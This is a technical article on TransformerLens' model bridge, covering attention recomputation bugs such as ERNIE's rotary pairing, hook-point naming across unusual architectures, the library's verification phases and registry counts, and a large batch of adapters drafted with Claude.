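Recomputation can go wrong with ERNIE 4.5, a model family from the Chinese company Baidu. The dense version has the same layout as Llama, but its rotary encoding pairs neighbouring entries in each query and key vector, whereas Llama's pairs each entry in the first half of the vector with the corresponding entry in the second half.

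In this example, the query is (1, 2, 3, 4), at a position where the first pair has turned by 90 degrees and the second, slower pair has hardly moved. Turning a pair (a, b) by 90 degrees gives (−b, a). The last column shows the query's dot product with the first token's key, (1, 2, 3, 4), which isn't rotated.

| Convention | Pairs | Rotated query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | (1, 3) and (2, 4) | (−3, 2, 1, 4) | 20 |
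| ERNIE | (1, 2) and (3, 4) | (−2, 1, 3, 4) | 25 |

The bridge's attention code always used Llama's convention. While adding ERNIE in summer 2026, TransformerLens contributors found that this shifted the model's logits by up to 13.6, according to commit messages in the repository copy. The maintainers normally see differences below 0.00005 with 32-bit numbers and eager attention. An error of 13.6 in the gap between two tokens' logits changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 800,000.

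The contributors fixed the problem in the same commit that added the ERNIE adapter. The bridge already had a setting for adjacent pairs, but its attention code had ignored it. The next adapter in the batch, for dense GLM models, reused the corrected code, and its logits matched Hugging Face's exactly. Recomputed attention can therefore be as accurate as the original.

A one-token prompt wouldn't have exposed the error, because a token that can attend only to itself has an attention probability of 1 whatever the score.

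The same batch of adapters revealed other mistakes in the bridge's attention code.

| Model | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BitNet | no normalization before the output matrix | logits off by hundreds |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | ignored a setting for the rotation order | attention output off by about 0.005 |
| Seed-OSS | dropout stayed on outside training | different results on each run |

The mistakes with BitNet and GLM-4.7-Flash involved features of those particular models, but the dropout problem made results random for any model whose configuration had dropout above zero and whose attention the bridge recomputed. Someone studying such a model might have blamed the variation on their own experiment. All three problems now have fixes.

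For some models, the contributors chose delegation. Llama 4 represents its rotations with complex numbers, leaves out position encoding in some layers and divides long texts into chunks. Its adapter calls the original attention module instead of reimplementing these features. The adapter for Trinity, a model family from the American company Arcee AI, does the same. This avoids introducing reimplementation errors into the outputs, but researchers can't edit the attention scores or probabilities as they can in Llama 3.

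Delegation can also hide a labelling mistake. If an adapter swapped the names of two delegated modules, the original code would still call the right module at each step, so the output would be correct, but each hook point would return the other's activations. In a recomputed module, swapping queries and values would usually change the output, so a parity test would catch the mistake.

A fair comparison must also account for the recomputed attention. The bridge loads every model with eager attention, which can differ from Hugging Face's faster default by about 0.001 in 32-bit precision. A researcher who compares the two may suspect a bug that doesn't exist.

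### Keeping up with Transformers

An adapter is short, but it depends on details that Hugging Face can change. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a set of rules for coding agents contributing to the library, warns that any minor release of Transformers can break component mappings. It requires Transformers 5.4.0 or later and sets no upper limit. Since Hugging Face aims to publish a minor release every week, a fresh installation may combine TransformerLens with a version of Transformers that its maintainers haven't tested. Researchers who use the bridge should therefore pin the versions of both libraries.

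Each part of the bridge has its own upkeep.

| Part | What creates work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Config attributes | a setting that the bridge's own code needs | Gemma 2's cap on attention scores |
| Component mapping | renamed, merged or split modules | separate query, key and value matrices joined into one |
| Weight conversions | a new matrix layout | GPT-2's combined matrix |
| Aliases | an old name with no clear equivalent | `hook_pos_embed` in Llama |
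| Compatibility mode | a new kind of normalization | Nemotron's scales |
| Outside adapters | changes in either library | a new major version of TransformerLens |
| Recomputed attention | any change to the original calculation | ERNIE's rotation |

Config attributes take more work than their short list suggests. The bridge's code can read a setting from Hugging Face's configuration only if someone has copied it across. According to the maintainers, contributors often have to copy settings such as the attention window, the two soft caps and Gemma's attention scale. If the bridge delegated all attention to the original code, that code would read most of these settings itself. The most frequent adapter bug on the maintainers' list is a mismatch in the rotary settings, followed by a wrong number of key and value heads. Both bugs could also occur in a reimplementation.

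Wrappers must also return results in the form that the surrounding code expects. In OpenAI's first GPT model, the block joins the attention module's results to a list and crashes if they are a tuple, so the model's adapter has a special attention wrapper that returns a list. If Hugging Face changes a return type again, as it did in version 4.54, the bridge's maintainers may have to update the wrappers, but they can do it once for all users.

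Some models come with their own modeling files, written for Transformers 4, which call functions that version 5 removed. TransformerLens can restore three of these functions, according to its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.compat module*. It patches the Transformers library in memory, which affects every model the researcher loads later in the same session. The maintainers consider this acceptable because the patch only adds missing functions, and they plan to remove the patch when the models no longer need it.

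For now, they also have to maintain HookedTransformer. A contributor who changes shared behaviour must update both systems in the same pull request. HookedTransformer's end-to-end tests are currently switched off, so changes to it need extra checking by hand. Larson intends to remove the class in the next major version.

### What version 3.0 left out

The bridge didn't have everything HookedTransformer offered. At the 3.0 release, Larson listed four loading options that it lacked:

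- `n_devices` splits a model across several GPUs.
- `n_ctx` changes the maximum length of the input.
- `first_n_layers` loads only the first part of a model.
- `move_to_device` controls whether the library moves the model to a GPU.

The loss of multi-device loading was probably the most serious. The bridge loads weights in 32-bit precision by default, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 32 GB of memory for its weights alone, more than many GPUs have. Larson hoped to restore multi-device loading within three months.

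He met that target. By June 2026, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* again listed `n_devices` and `n_ctx` as loading options, along with two new ones that control which parts of the model go on which device and how much memory each device may use. The other two options, `first_n_layers` and `move_to_device`, had not returned. The migration guide still describes `n_devices` and `n_ctx` as removed, so a reader of that page alone could wrongly conclude that the bridge can't load a large model. According to the June documentation, researchers can also use a quantized model, whose weights take up fewer bits, by loading it with Hugging Face's tools and passing it to the bridge.

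The bridge now raises an error for `start_at_layer`, and its design may make the option hard to restore. In HookedTransformer, the option let a researcher supply a saved residual stream and run only the remaining blocks. In the bridge, Hugging Face's code controls the loop over the blocks, and the maintainers found no way to enter it partway through that wouldn't be fragile or wouldn't corrupt the model's state.

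A researcher can get the same result by running the whole model and replacing the activation at, for example, `blocks.30.hook_in`. This takes longer because a 40-block model then computes all 40 blocks instead of only the last 10. The difference hardly matters for a single prompt, but an experiment that repeats the last 10 blocks thousands of times could take around four times as long. Researchers can still stop a run early.

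When a researcher passes a string to the bridge to study the model's activations, the bridge adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the front by default, as HookedTransformer did. Its `generate` function accepts the setting that controls this but ignores it and follows the tokenizer's own rule. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add the token, so the activations and the generated text may come from slightly different inputs. Converting the prompt to tokens once and passing those tokens to both functions avoids the problem.

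People who depend on `start_at_layer` can stay on HookedTransformer throughout the 3.x releases, as long as it already supports the model they want.

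## What happens when a new architecture does not fit the shared names?

The standard hook names in TransformerLens are based on the layout that GPT-2 and Llama share. Models with this layout have a single residual stream, and every block has attention and an MLP, with a normalization before each.

When a new model doesn't fit the shared names, whoever writes its adapter can leave a name out, attach it to the nearest equivalent or add a new one. A script that uses a missing name stops with an error, but if the name is attached to a near equivalent, the script still runs and the researcher may misinterpret the results.

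Some mismatches are small. Laguna, a coding model from the company poolside, has more attention heads in some layers than in others. Researchers can still hook its queries, but code that stacks every layer's query weights into one tensor will fail.

### Many experts instead of one MLP

Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral use a router to pick a few experts for each token. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, OLMoE has 64 experts and the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 has 128. Both use eight per token.

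In mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE, the hook points for attention, the residual stream, and the input and output of the whole MLP keep their meaning. But `mlp.hook_pre` normally gives one vector of intermediate activations per token, and in OLMoE each token has eight, from different experts. These models store their experts' weights together, so no expert has its own module to hook. A researcher can still compute one expert's activations by saving the vector at `mlp.hook_in` and multiplying it by that expert's slice of the weights, but this method can't edit the activations during the run.

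The bridge adds a new hook point, `hook_router_scores`. For Llama 4 it gives the router's raw scores, and their meaning depends on the next step. If a router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a softmax turns them into shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which sum to 1. A sigmoid treats each score separately and gives 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. MiniMax M2.5 uses a sigmoid and also has a trained correction for each expert, so the expert with the highest raw score may not be the one the model picks. A researcher who compares routers across models should therefore compare which experts run and with what weight.

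Llama 4 and ERNIE 4.5 also keep an ordinary MLP in some layers, so code that loops over the layers has to check each one for a router. JetMoE has experts in its attention too, each with its own query and output matrices. There is no single set of queries to hook, so its adapter provides hooks for the attention router and the shared keys and values instead.

Weight processing still works in principle, but the normalization scales must be folded into the router and every expert, since they all take the normalized vector as input. When TransformerLens contributors folded the scales of Trinity-Nano, which has 6 billion parameters, its loss rose from 2.34 to 10.87. The probability it assigned to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,000 on (geometric) average. The contributors blamed Trinity's extra normalizations after attention and the MLP, and turned folding off.

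That explanation may be incomplete, because normalizations later in the block don't make folding inexact. Trinity also has a router and a gate on its attention output, and failing to fold the scales into either one could also have raised the loss.

### State-space layers instead of attention

Instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones, a state-space model such as Mamba keeps a running summary of the text, called the state, and updates it at every token. In simplified form, for one head:

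hₜ = aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ · xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. The decay aₜ controls how much of the old state the model keeps, the vector Bₜ controls what it writes to the state, and the vector Cₜ controls what it reads from the state.

In Mamba, the token embedding, the residual stream between blocks and the logits keep their meaning. There are no queries, keys, values or attention probabilities, and the original Mamba lacks a separate MLP and the residual stream between attention and the MLP. Mamba also has no positional embeddings, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba module*.

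The new hook points are placed around the matrices and the short convolution inside the layer's "mixer", and they differ between versions of Mamba. Mamba-2 merges several of Mamba-1's projections into one and splits the computation into heads, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba2 module*.

Researchers can recover something like an attention pattern from Mamba-2. The output at token t is a weighted sum of the inputs up to and including t, where the weight on token s is Cₜ · Bₛ times every decay between s and t. TransformerLens has a function that computes these weights from saved activations, in its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module*. If every decay is 0.5 and every Cₜ · Bₛ is 1, the third token puts weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the first three tokens.

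These weights can be negative, and they sum to 1.75, whereas attention probabilities sum to 1. The function calculates them after the run, so changing them doesn't affect the model's output. The convolution's hook point also works only while the model reads the prompt, not while it generates text. A researcher who gives Mamba-2 a 5-token prompt and generates 20 more tokens gets convolution activations for only the first 5.

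IBM's hybrid model Bamba uses Mamba-2 in some layers and Llama-style attention in others, with a gated MLP in every layer. The MLP hook points therefore work throughout the model, but `blocks.5.attn` may exist when `blocks.6.attn` does not. The bridge has no common name for the part of a layer that moves information between tokens.

| Model | What moves information between tokens | Name in the bridge |
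|---|---|---|
| Llama | attention | `attn` |
| Bamba, some layers | Mamba-2 | `mixer` |
| Qwen3.5, some layers | a form of linear attention | `linear_attn` |
| RWKV-4, a recurrent language model | time mixing | `hook_time_mix_...` |
| HyenaDNA, a model of DNA | long convolution | `hook_mixer_in`, `hook_mixer_out` |

A researcher who wants to know how much information each layer of Qwen3.5 moves between tokens has to combine `attn` and `linear_attn` by hand. A shared name for the output of the part of the layer that moves this information would be useful, because that part has the same role in all five models.

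Folding can still work in Mamba, because each block's normalization feeds a linear projection, but Mamba's layers have no value biases to move. According to an April 2026 comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026), state-space models lacked the hook points and weights that the library's standard checks expected. By the summer, contributors were running those checks on Bamba and FalconMamba, a close relative of Mamba-1.

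### Normalization in unusual places

BitNet and LG's EXAONE 4.0 models have all the usual parts, but their normalizations are in different places.

| Model | Before attention | On the heads' results | After attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | yes | no | no |
| BitNet | yes | yes | no |
| EXAONE 4.0 | no | no | yes |
| Trinity | yes | no | yes |

In Llama, `hook_z` gives the output of each attention head separately. BitNet normalizes these outputs across heads before the hook point, so each value at `hook_z` depends on all the heads.

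Suppose two heads produce one number each, 2 and 14. Their root mean square is 10, so BitNet passes 0.2 and 1.4 to the output matrix (ignoring learned scales). If a researcher sets the second head to zero at `hook_z`, after the normalization, the first still contributes 0.2. If the researcher removes the second head before the normalization, the root mean square drops to 1.41 and the first head's number rises to 1.41, about seven times its normal size. Both are reasonable ways to remove a head, but only removing it before the normalization includes its effect on the scale of the other heads. In Llama, both methods give the same result.

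The MLP has a similar normalization before its last matrix. The residual stream and the outputs of attention and the MLP keep their usual meaning in BitNet. Folding is off because the library's code for processed attention has no step for the extra normalization.

EXAONE 4.0 normalizes only what comes out of attention and the MLP:

y = x + Norm₁(Attention(x))

z = y + Norm₂(MLP(y))

The residual stream entering and leaving the block is still easy to identify, but several other names become ambiguous. `attn.hook_out` gives the attention output before Norm₁, but the model adds the output of Norm₁ to the stream. For OLMo 2, which has the same layout, the adapter names Norm₁ `ln1` and Norm₂ `ln2`. `ln1.hook_out` is therefore the normalized attention output in OLMo 2, whereas in Llama it is the input to attention.

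The old name `hook_resid_mid` can also point to the wrong activation. By default it points to the input of `ln2`, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*. In Llama that input is the residual stream between attention and the MLP, but with OLMo 2's mapping it would be the MLP's output, and the stream would be at `mlp.hook_in`. An adapter can override the default, and under the library's rules contributors should check for `resid_mid` rather than assume it exists. The addition check suggested earlier for `attn.hook_out` would also reveal a mistake here.

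The normalizations in EXAONE 4.0, like Gemma 2's extra ones, have no matrix after them to fold their learned scales into. Centring the attention output matrix would change what Norm₁ divides by, so the contributors excluded that as well. The normalizations in nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, have no learned scales to fold.

### Several residual streams

Gemma 3n, a Google model for phones and laptops, uses a technique called AltUp (alternating updates) to carry several versions of the residual stream in parallel. Each block runs attention and the MLP on one of them, the active stream, and uses the result to update the others.

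In the bridge, `hook_in` and `hook_out` give the full stack, while `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` give the active stream in the usual shape. The old and new names refer to the same tensor in most models, but not here.

With two prompts of five tokens each, applying `[:, -1]` to `hook_in` in Llama selects the last token of each prompt. In Gemma 3n, the first index runs over the four streams and the second over prompts, so the same code selects all five tokens of the second prompt in every stream. The old names are safer for a script written for one stream.

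Even with the right shape, an edit to the active stream in Gemma 3n differs from an edit to the residual stream in Llama. If a researcher replaces Llama's whole residual stream after block 10, at every token, the later blocks receive only what the replacement contains. In Gemma 3n, the other streams still carry information from the original prompt. Replacing the active stream might have a small effect because block 10 is unimportant, or because the information reached later blocks through the other streams. Replacing the full stack at `hook_out` is closer to the Llama experiment.

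The attention and MLP hook points inside each block keep their meaning. Folding should also be possible wherever a normalization feeds directly into matrices, but any step that changes what goes into the stream has to account for the mixing between streams.

Qwen3-VL, which accepts images, has one residual stream but breaks the common assumption that the stream leaving one block equals the stream entering the next. After some early blocks, Hugging Face's code adds image features to the stream at the positions of image tokens. No module performs this addition, so the bridge has no hook point for it, although researchers can hook the modules that produce the features.

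### The same name before and after scaling

A shared name can refer to different quantities in two models even when both have the part it names. For example, the translation models Marian, from the Helsinki-NLP research group, and M2M100, from Meta, both multiply their token embeddings by the square root of the model's width. Marian does this after the embedding module returns, while M2M100 does it inside the module. `embed.hook_out` therefore gives unscaled embeddings in Marian and scaled ones in M2M100.

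For a model of width 1,024, the scaling factor is 32, so an entry of 0.02 becomes 0.64. A researcher who compared the size of the embeddings at this hook point with that of the first block's contribution would underestimate Marian's embeddings by a factor of 32. Edits are also affected, because Marian multiplies a vector added at this hook point by 32 before it enters the stream, while in M2M100 the vector enters unchanged.

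Both adapters are faithful to the original code, and both models' logits match Hugging Face's. The problem is that the hook point is defined by its module instead of by the quantity it captures. *candle-mi*, an interpretability library written in Rust, defines `hook_embed` as the embedding after any scaling. That rule would make the two models comparable, but Marian's hook point would have to move to a place where the original code has no module boundary.

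RWKV-4 has the same problem within a single model. To keep numbers small, Hugging Face's code halves the residual stream at regular intervals (every six layers in the models that TransformerLens contributors tested) and shrinks later weights to compensate. A plot of the stream's size by layer would show sudden drops unrelated to what the model has learned.

### interp-engine's 34 points

Neuronpedia took a different approach with interp-engine, released on 31 August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points that work across architectures "from GPT2 to Gemma 4", including points for models with several residual streams. Neuronpedia built interp-engine to run its own site, which had previously used NNsight for some models, including gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B, according to an earlier Neuronpedia update.

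A fixed list of 34 names is much longer than nnterp's but still short enough for one diagram. The project's website has a diagram of each major architecture with its hook points marked, along with how the software derives each point and code for reading it. Users can also view two architectures side by side, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The diagrams address the Marian problem better than a list of names does, because a researcher can see whether a point comes before or after an operation. But GPT-2 and Gemma 4 are not a hard test of the list, since both have attention. A model like Mamba would be a harder test because it would leave many attention points empty.

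The other main difference is speed. By default, interp-engine runs models on vLLM, which is designed to serve language models to many users at once. Lin, who wrote the tool, reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 7 times the speed on one interpretability task with the same model. Transformers is an easy baseline, though, because it isn't designed mainly for fast serving.

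Other tools built on vLLM are a more informative comparison. *vLLM-Lens*, a post introducing a plugin of that name, claims the plugin is 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU and says a planned version of NNsight should close the gap.

Speed matters most for large datasets. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of collecting activations on 3 billion tokens, which would take almost a year at 100 tokens per second. A researcher who studies 50 prompts would hardly notice the difference in speed.

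### Depending on vLLM as well as Transformers

vLLM has its own code for many popular architectures, optimized for speed. A tool that uses this code is wrapping a reimplementation, so a correction in Transformers reaches it only after someone makes the same correction in vLLM.

vLLM can run other models from their Transformers modeling files, so its developers don't have to port them, but its source code shows that it replaces each model's attention with its own. At least one version also rejects models run this way if they are in MXFP4, the 4-bit format in which OpenAI published gpt-oss, so they need dedicated vLLM code or a checkpoint in another format. A new architecture can work in Transformers on release day and still be unavailable in interp-engine, either because vLLM can't run it or because nobody has located the 34 points in vLLM's version.

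Serving engines also make activations harder to reach. They process tokens from many requests together, so the tool has to work out which activation belongs to which prompt. They may split a matrix across several GPUs, so that each GPU holds only some of the heads. Their attention code, like the faster attention code in Transformers, doesn't normally produce attention probabilities. According to Lin, standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, and interp-engine adds the rest. Goodfire's engineers found they couldn't simply hook the model and save the tensors. They modified a copy of SGLang, a rival engine, because they expected it to need fewer changes. Whoever maintains such a copy has to merge in the engine's later updates.

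These additions can limit what researchers measure. Users have to edit vLLM-Lens's source code to add a hook point, according to its package page, *vLLM-lens*. Researchers have to enter the points they need into interp-engine's memory calculator before it recommends a GPU, and interp-engine's fastest mode uses more memory. Pinning a project that uses interp-engine means fixing the versions of interp-engine, vLLM and Transformers.

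### How many names should a tool have?

TransformerLens' *The Hook System* calls HookedTransformer's names "uniform across architectures" and the bridge's names "architecture-native". The bridge still uses the same names for ordinary parts across architectures, but adapters can add others, such as a name for a hook point for the gate in Qwen3.5's attention.

The best argument for a small vocabulary is that each name can mean the same thing in every model. A study that applies the logit lens to 30 models needs the residual stream after each block, the final normalization and the unembedding, which nearly every language model has. With only a few names, maintainers can define each one exactly and check it for every architecture. Researchers can then attribute differences in the results to the models instead of the tool. Maintainers must check each extra name just as carefully for every new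 model, and a name can easily end up on the wrong tensor, as `hook_resid_mid` shows.

A large vocabulary is better for studying what makes a model unusual. Explaining why OLMoE sends a token to a particular expert requires the router's scores, and studying memory in Mamba requires its decays. A small vocabulary leaves these out, which would push researchers towards the parts of new models that resemble old ones. It can also hide differences, as when the active stream in Gemma 3n looks like an ordinary residual stream.

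A tool can keep a small core of strictly defined names and give everything else a name specific to its architecture. If a model has no equivalent for a core name, the tool should raise an error instead of returning the closest match. Some scripts will then fail on new models, but a researcher can fix a failed script in an afternoon, while a mislabelled activation may end up in a published result.

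candle-mi comes close to this design. It has a fixed list of names and accepts any other text as a custom hook point. The weakness is that it also accepts typing mistakes, so a misspelled `blocks.5.attn.hook_patern` becomes a custom hook point that no model has. Researchers can avoid this by using the library's built-in constants, which the Rust compiler checks before the program runs.

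## How are new ports checked, and how much can coding agents do?

The word "supported" on a list of models can mean any of four things:

1. The model loads and runs.
2. Its final logits match those of the original code.
3. Each hook point gives the activation that its name describes, with the right values.
4. An edit at a hook point changes the rest of the computation as the researcher intended.

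Most interpretability experiments depend on the third or fourth, but the first two are much easier to test.

### Why matching logits are not enough

A ported model that loads may still be badly wrong. AWS Neuron's *Canonical Model*, a guide to porting models to Amazon's AI chips, warns that transposing the wrong dimension of a weight gives a model that runs but outputs "fluent-looking garbage". Comparing its logits with the original model's would catch this.

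A logit comparison doesn't catch a hook in the wrong place. Suppose an attention head reads two tokens with values 4 and 8 and gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Three tools run the same original code, so their logits are identical. A researcher then uses each tool to set the first probability to zero.

| Where the tool's hook is | Probabilities it reads | Head's output after the edit |
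|---|---|---|
| between the softmax and the average | 0.75 and 0.25 | 2 |
| on a copy returned after the average | 0.75 and 0.25 | 5 |
| on the neighbouring head, by mistake | 0.10 and 0.90 | 5 |

Comparing the probabilities with those from a trusted tool exposes the third hook but not the second. Checking that the edit changes the model's logits exposes the second hook but misses the third, because the third hook's edit does change the logits, though it acts on the wrong head. To catch both, someone has to work out that the head's output should be 2 and check that it is.

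### What verify_models tests

TransformerLens checks its adapters with a program named `verify_models`. Four of its phases apply to ordinary language models, and two more cover images and audio. TransformerLens' *Model Registry* lists the minimum scores.

| Phase | What it checks | Minimum score | Result of a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | outputs match Hugging Face's | 100 | the model fails |
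| 2 | hooks fire and gradients flow | 75 | the model fails |
| 3 | weight processing preserves the outputs | 75 | the model fails |
| 4 | quality of generated text | 50 | a note in the registry |

Phase 1 also tests a model's components one at a time, by giving the bridge's version and the original the same input. For Trinity-Nano, it tested 499 components. These tests partly support the third claim. But when the bridge delegates a component, both versions run the same code, so the test would probably miss a label attached to the wrong module.

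In the first three phases, the score seems to be the percentage of tests passed. For example, one model failed a single hook test in phase 2 and scored 92.3, which is 12 out of 13. A threshold of 75 would let a model fail three of those 13 tests, but two tests in phases 2 and 3, which compare the logits and the loss, are compulsory.

Phase 4 is the least informative. GPT-2 scores the generated text, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*, and the project tests only English. Meta's translation model M2M100 scored 38.6 even though the bridge generated exactly the same tokens as the original, because the test didn't specify a target language. A tiny MiniMax model with random weights scored 70.2, while a trained EXAONE 4.0 model scored 67.4. The maintainers treat this phase as a measure of quality rather than correctness, and a model can't fail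 because of a low score.

After a run, the program records the model's status. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.schemas module* defines 0 as unverified, 1 as verified, 2 as skipped and 3 as failed. Most skipped models are probably too large for the tester's machine. The maintainers warn that a verified model may still have a bug, and they recommend investigating any small model that scores well below 100 in phase 4.

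An adapter's author can also exclude a phase that doesn't suit the architecture. VaultGemma, a Google model trained with a privacy technique, has verified status, with scores of 100, 100 and 94.7 in phases 1, 2 and 4. The contributors left out phase 3 because compatibility mode shifted the model's logits by 9.6 even with every weight change turned off. They noted this in a comment in the adapter, but a researcher who checks only the status won't know to avoid compatibility mode.

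The compulsory tests have a more general gap because they compare the bridge with HookedTransformer, which does not support most new architectures. The command TransformerLens recommends to adapter authors also turns this comparison off. As a result, adapters for GLM and the code model StarCoder2 scored 100 in phase 3 in summer 2026, even though neither worked properly in compatibility mode.

A code review flagged the adapters for GLM, StarCoder2 and OpenAI's first GPT model. GLM was expected in the review to give wrong results without an error, but it crashed when the contributors ran compatibility mode. StarCoder2's log-probabilities were off by 0.03, and GPT was fine. After the fix, the differences for GLM and StarCoder2 were about two millionths or less.

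### Checks in nnterp and interp-engine

nnterp runs its tests every time a researcher loads a model. They therefore cover the versions of Transformers and nnterp actually installed, whereas a status in the TransformerLens registry describes a past run on someone else's machine. This is how nnterp caught the changed return type in Transformers 4.54 on the first day.

Dumas lists four checks, each of which catches a different kind of mistake.

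| Check | Mistake it can catch | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| outputs have the expected shapes | a tuple where nnterp expects a tensor | attention and MLP outputs swapped |
| attention probabilities sum to 1 | scores read before the softmax | probabilities from the wrong layer |
| edits change the model's output | an edit to an unused copy | an edit to the wrong component |
| skipping layers preserves causality | a skipped layer that still affects the result | a wrong label inside a layer |

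The third check tests part of the fourth claim, which a logit comparison can't test at all. But the check shows only that an edit has some effect. Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and warns that they may not catch subtle mistakes in the attention hooks or the choice of modules. Anyone with an unusual model can run the full set of tests locally with one command.

Lin of Neuronpedia reports checking interp-engine against Hugging Face Transformers and other interpretability engines on more than 50 models. The comparisons revealed several wrong outputs from the other engines, which he helped fix. He published the comparison scripts with the code and plans to rerun them periodically.

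Comparing tools is a good way to find mislabelled activations, since two developers who map a model separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. It works less well when the developers share a source, because two tools that had both copied the wrong attention scale for Gemma 2 would have produced matching results. Lin's announcement doesn't list which of the 34 hook points the comparisons cover or how large a difference counts as a failure. Researchers who need a particular hook point can check the scripts.

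### How many of the 9,000 models had been verified?

The headline figures for TransformerLens 3.0 were 48 architectures and 9,000 models, and the project now lists over 50 architecture families. Its front page describes the models as ones that users can load, which is the first of the four claims.

The list comes from an automatic scan of Hugging Face that doesn't require loading the models. According to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, a model gets an entry if the first architecture named in its configuration file matches an adapter.

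Larson gave no total for verified models in the announcement. The earliest counts come from the project's history in July.

| Registry | Listed models | Verified models | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 release, 17 April 2026 | 9,000 | not given | unknown |
| before the update of July 2026 | 13,252 | 1,066 | 8.0% |
| after the scan of 7 July 2026 | 15,585 | 1,109 | 7.1% |

Even if the project had verified all 1,066 models by April, they would have been only about 12% of the 9,000. The verified share fell in July, although the number of verified models rose, because the scan added 2,333 entries and contributors verified far fewer.

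These percentages probably understate how reliable the library is. Many listed models are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, with different weights but identical code. If one checkpoint passes, another with the same settings will probably work too. `verify_models` also starts with the most downloaded models in each architecture, so the model a researcher chooses has a better than 7% chance of being verified.

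A model can still fail to load even if others in its family have been verified. The registry listed 11 models from the MPT family as verified, but the bridge couldn't load any MPT checkpoint in the newer Transformers format. Those checkpoints list their architecture as `MptForCausalLM`, and the library recognized only `MPTForCausalLM`. The existing test passed because it built a model directly in code and never looked up the name.

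Researchers can look up a particular model in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, which has columns for status, text quality, test date and notes.

### What a tiny model can show

Phase 1 needs two copies of a model in memory at once, the bridge's and the original. In 32-bit precision, each parameter takes 4 bytes, so two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take 56 GB, and two copies of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B take 288 GB. Contributors without that much memory use a tiny checkpoint, which has the same architecture but small matrices and usually random weights.

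A tiny checkpoint is a good way to test whether the adapter finds every module, reshapes each tensor correctly and calculates the same logits as the original model. The weights don't have to be useful, because the adapter and the original run the same ones. A tiny model with unusual settings can even be a stricter test than a real one. For example, a tiny GLM-4V with a single key and value head exposed a mistake in how the adapter reshaped biases.

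Tests with random weights miss some mistakes. Folding multiplies the next matrix by a normalization layer's learned scales, but these normally all start at 1, so skipping the multiplication changes nothing in a new model. In the earlier folding example, the scales were 2 and 0.5, so skipping it would change the outputs from 3.2 and −0.2 to 3.0 and −2.2. Mistakes in handling a bias can also go unnoticed if the bias starts at zero.

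This probably explains why the contributors missed Trinity's folding problem, described earlier, when they first added the adapter. A tiny version with random weights scored 100 in phase 3, and even the trained Trinity-Nano passed phases 1, 2 and 4. The contributors needed a trained model to find the problem.

A tiny model also can't be used to check whether the full one fits across several GPUs, whether rounding errors build up over 60 layers, or whether long prompts work. Some tiny models are themselves faulty. The tiny Llama 4 checkpoint had uninitialized expert weights, so even the original code produced invalid numbers, and the contributors had to fill in those weights before they could test anything.

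Routine tests don't fill the gap. They run on ordinary processors, and TransformerLens' *Contributing* asks developers to use one of a few small models. The largest of these is GPT-2, which is already "quite slow". Several of the new adapters have tests that need a download too large for these runs, so someone has to start them by hand. A later change to shared code could therefore break one of those adapters without anyone noticing.

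### 56 adapters in one pull request

Larson planned to speed up porting with a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. In April 2026 he described the tool as a first step towards possibly automating the work. By early summer, Claude Code users could start the process with the command `/add-model-support`.

The largest result so far is pull request 1542, "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep", which the TransformerLens project merged that summer. It lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author of every adapter. The 48 commits that add adapters cover 56 architectures, and the pull request also links three alternative architecture names to existing adapters. By comparison, TransformerLens 3.0 launched with 48 architectures in total.

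The count overstates how much new code the batch needed. NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 has the same layout as Qwen2-Audio, so its adapter inherits from the Qwen2-Audio adapter. Text-only and image versions of a family are also counted separately. Other adapters took more work, such as those for the DNA model HyenaDNA and the recurrent model RWKV-4, which don't use ordinary attention.

These five adapters show the range of the results, with the scores from when the contributors added them.

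| Adapter | Checkpoint tested | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | trained, 2.4 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| M2M100 | trained, 418 million parameters | 100 | 100 | not listed | 38.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | tiny, random weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | tiny, random weights | 100 | 100 | 85 | 69.3 |
| Trinity | tiny, random weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 47.4 |

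After adding most of the adapters, the contributors tried 67 more checkpoints of up to about 10 billion parameters. They reported 46 as newly verified, although the registry's total rose by only 43. Five runs took too long, and about ten multimodal models passed the first four phases but still needed the image test. This round tested Bamba and FalconMamba, among others, on trained weights.

About 15 of the 56 architectures still had results only from tiny random models. They include many of the models researchers are likely to ask for:

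- Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model
- MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7, each with over 100 billion parameters
- GLM-4.7-Flash
- Seed-OSS-36B
- Llama 4 Scout

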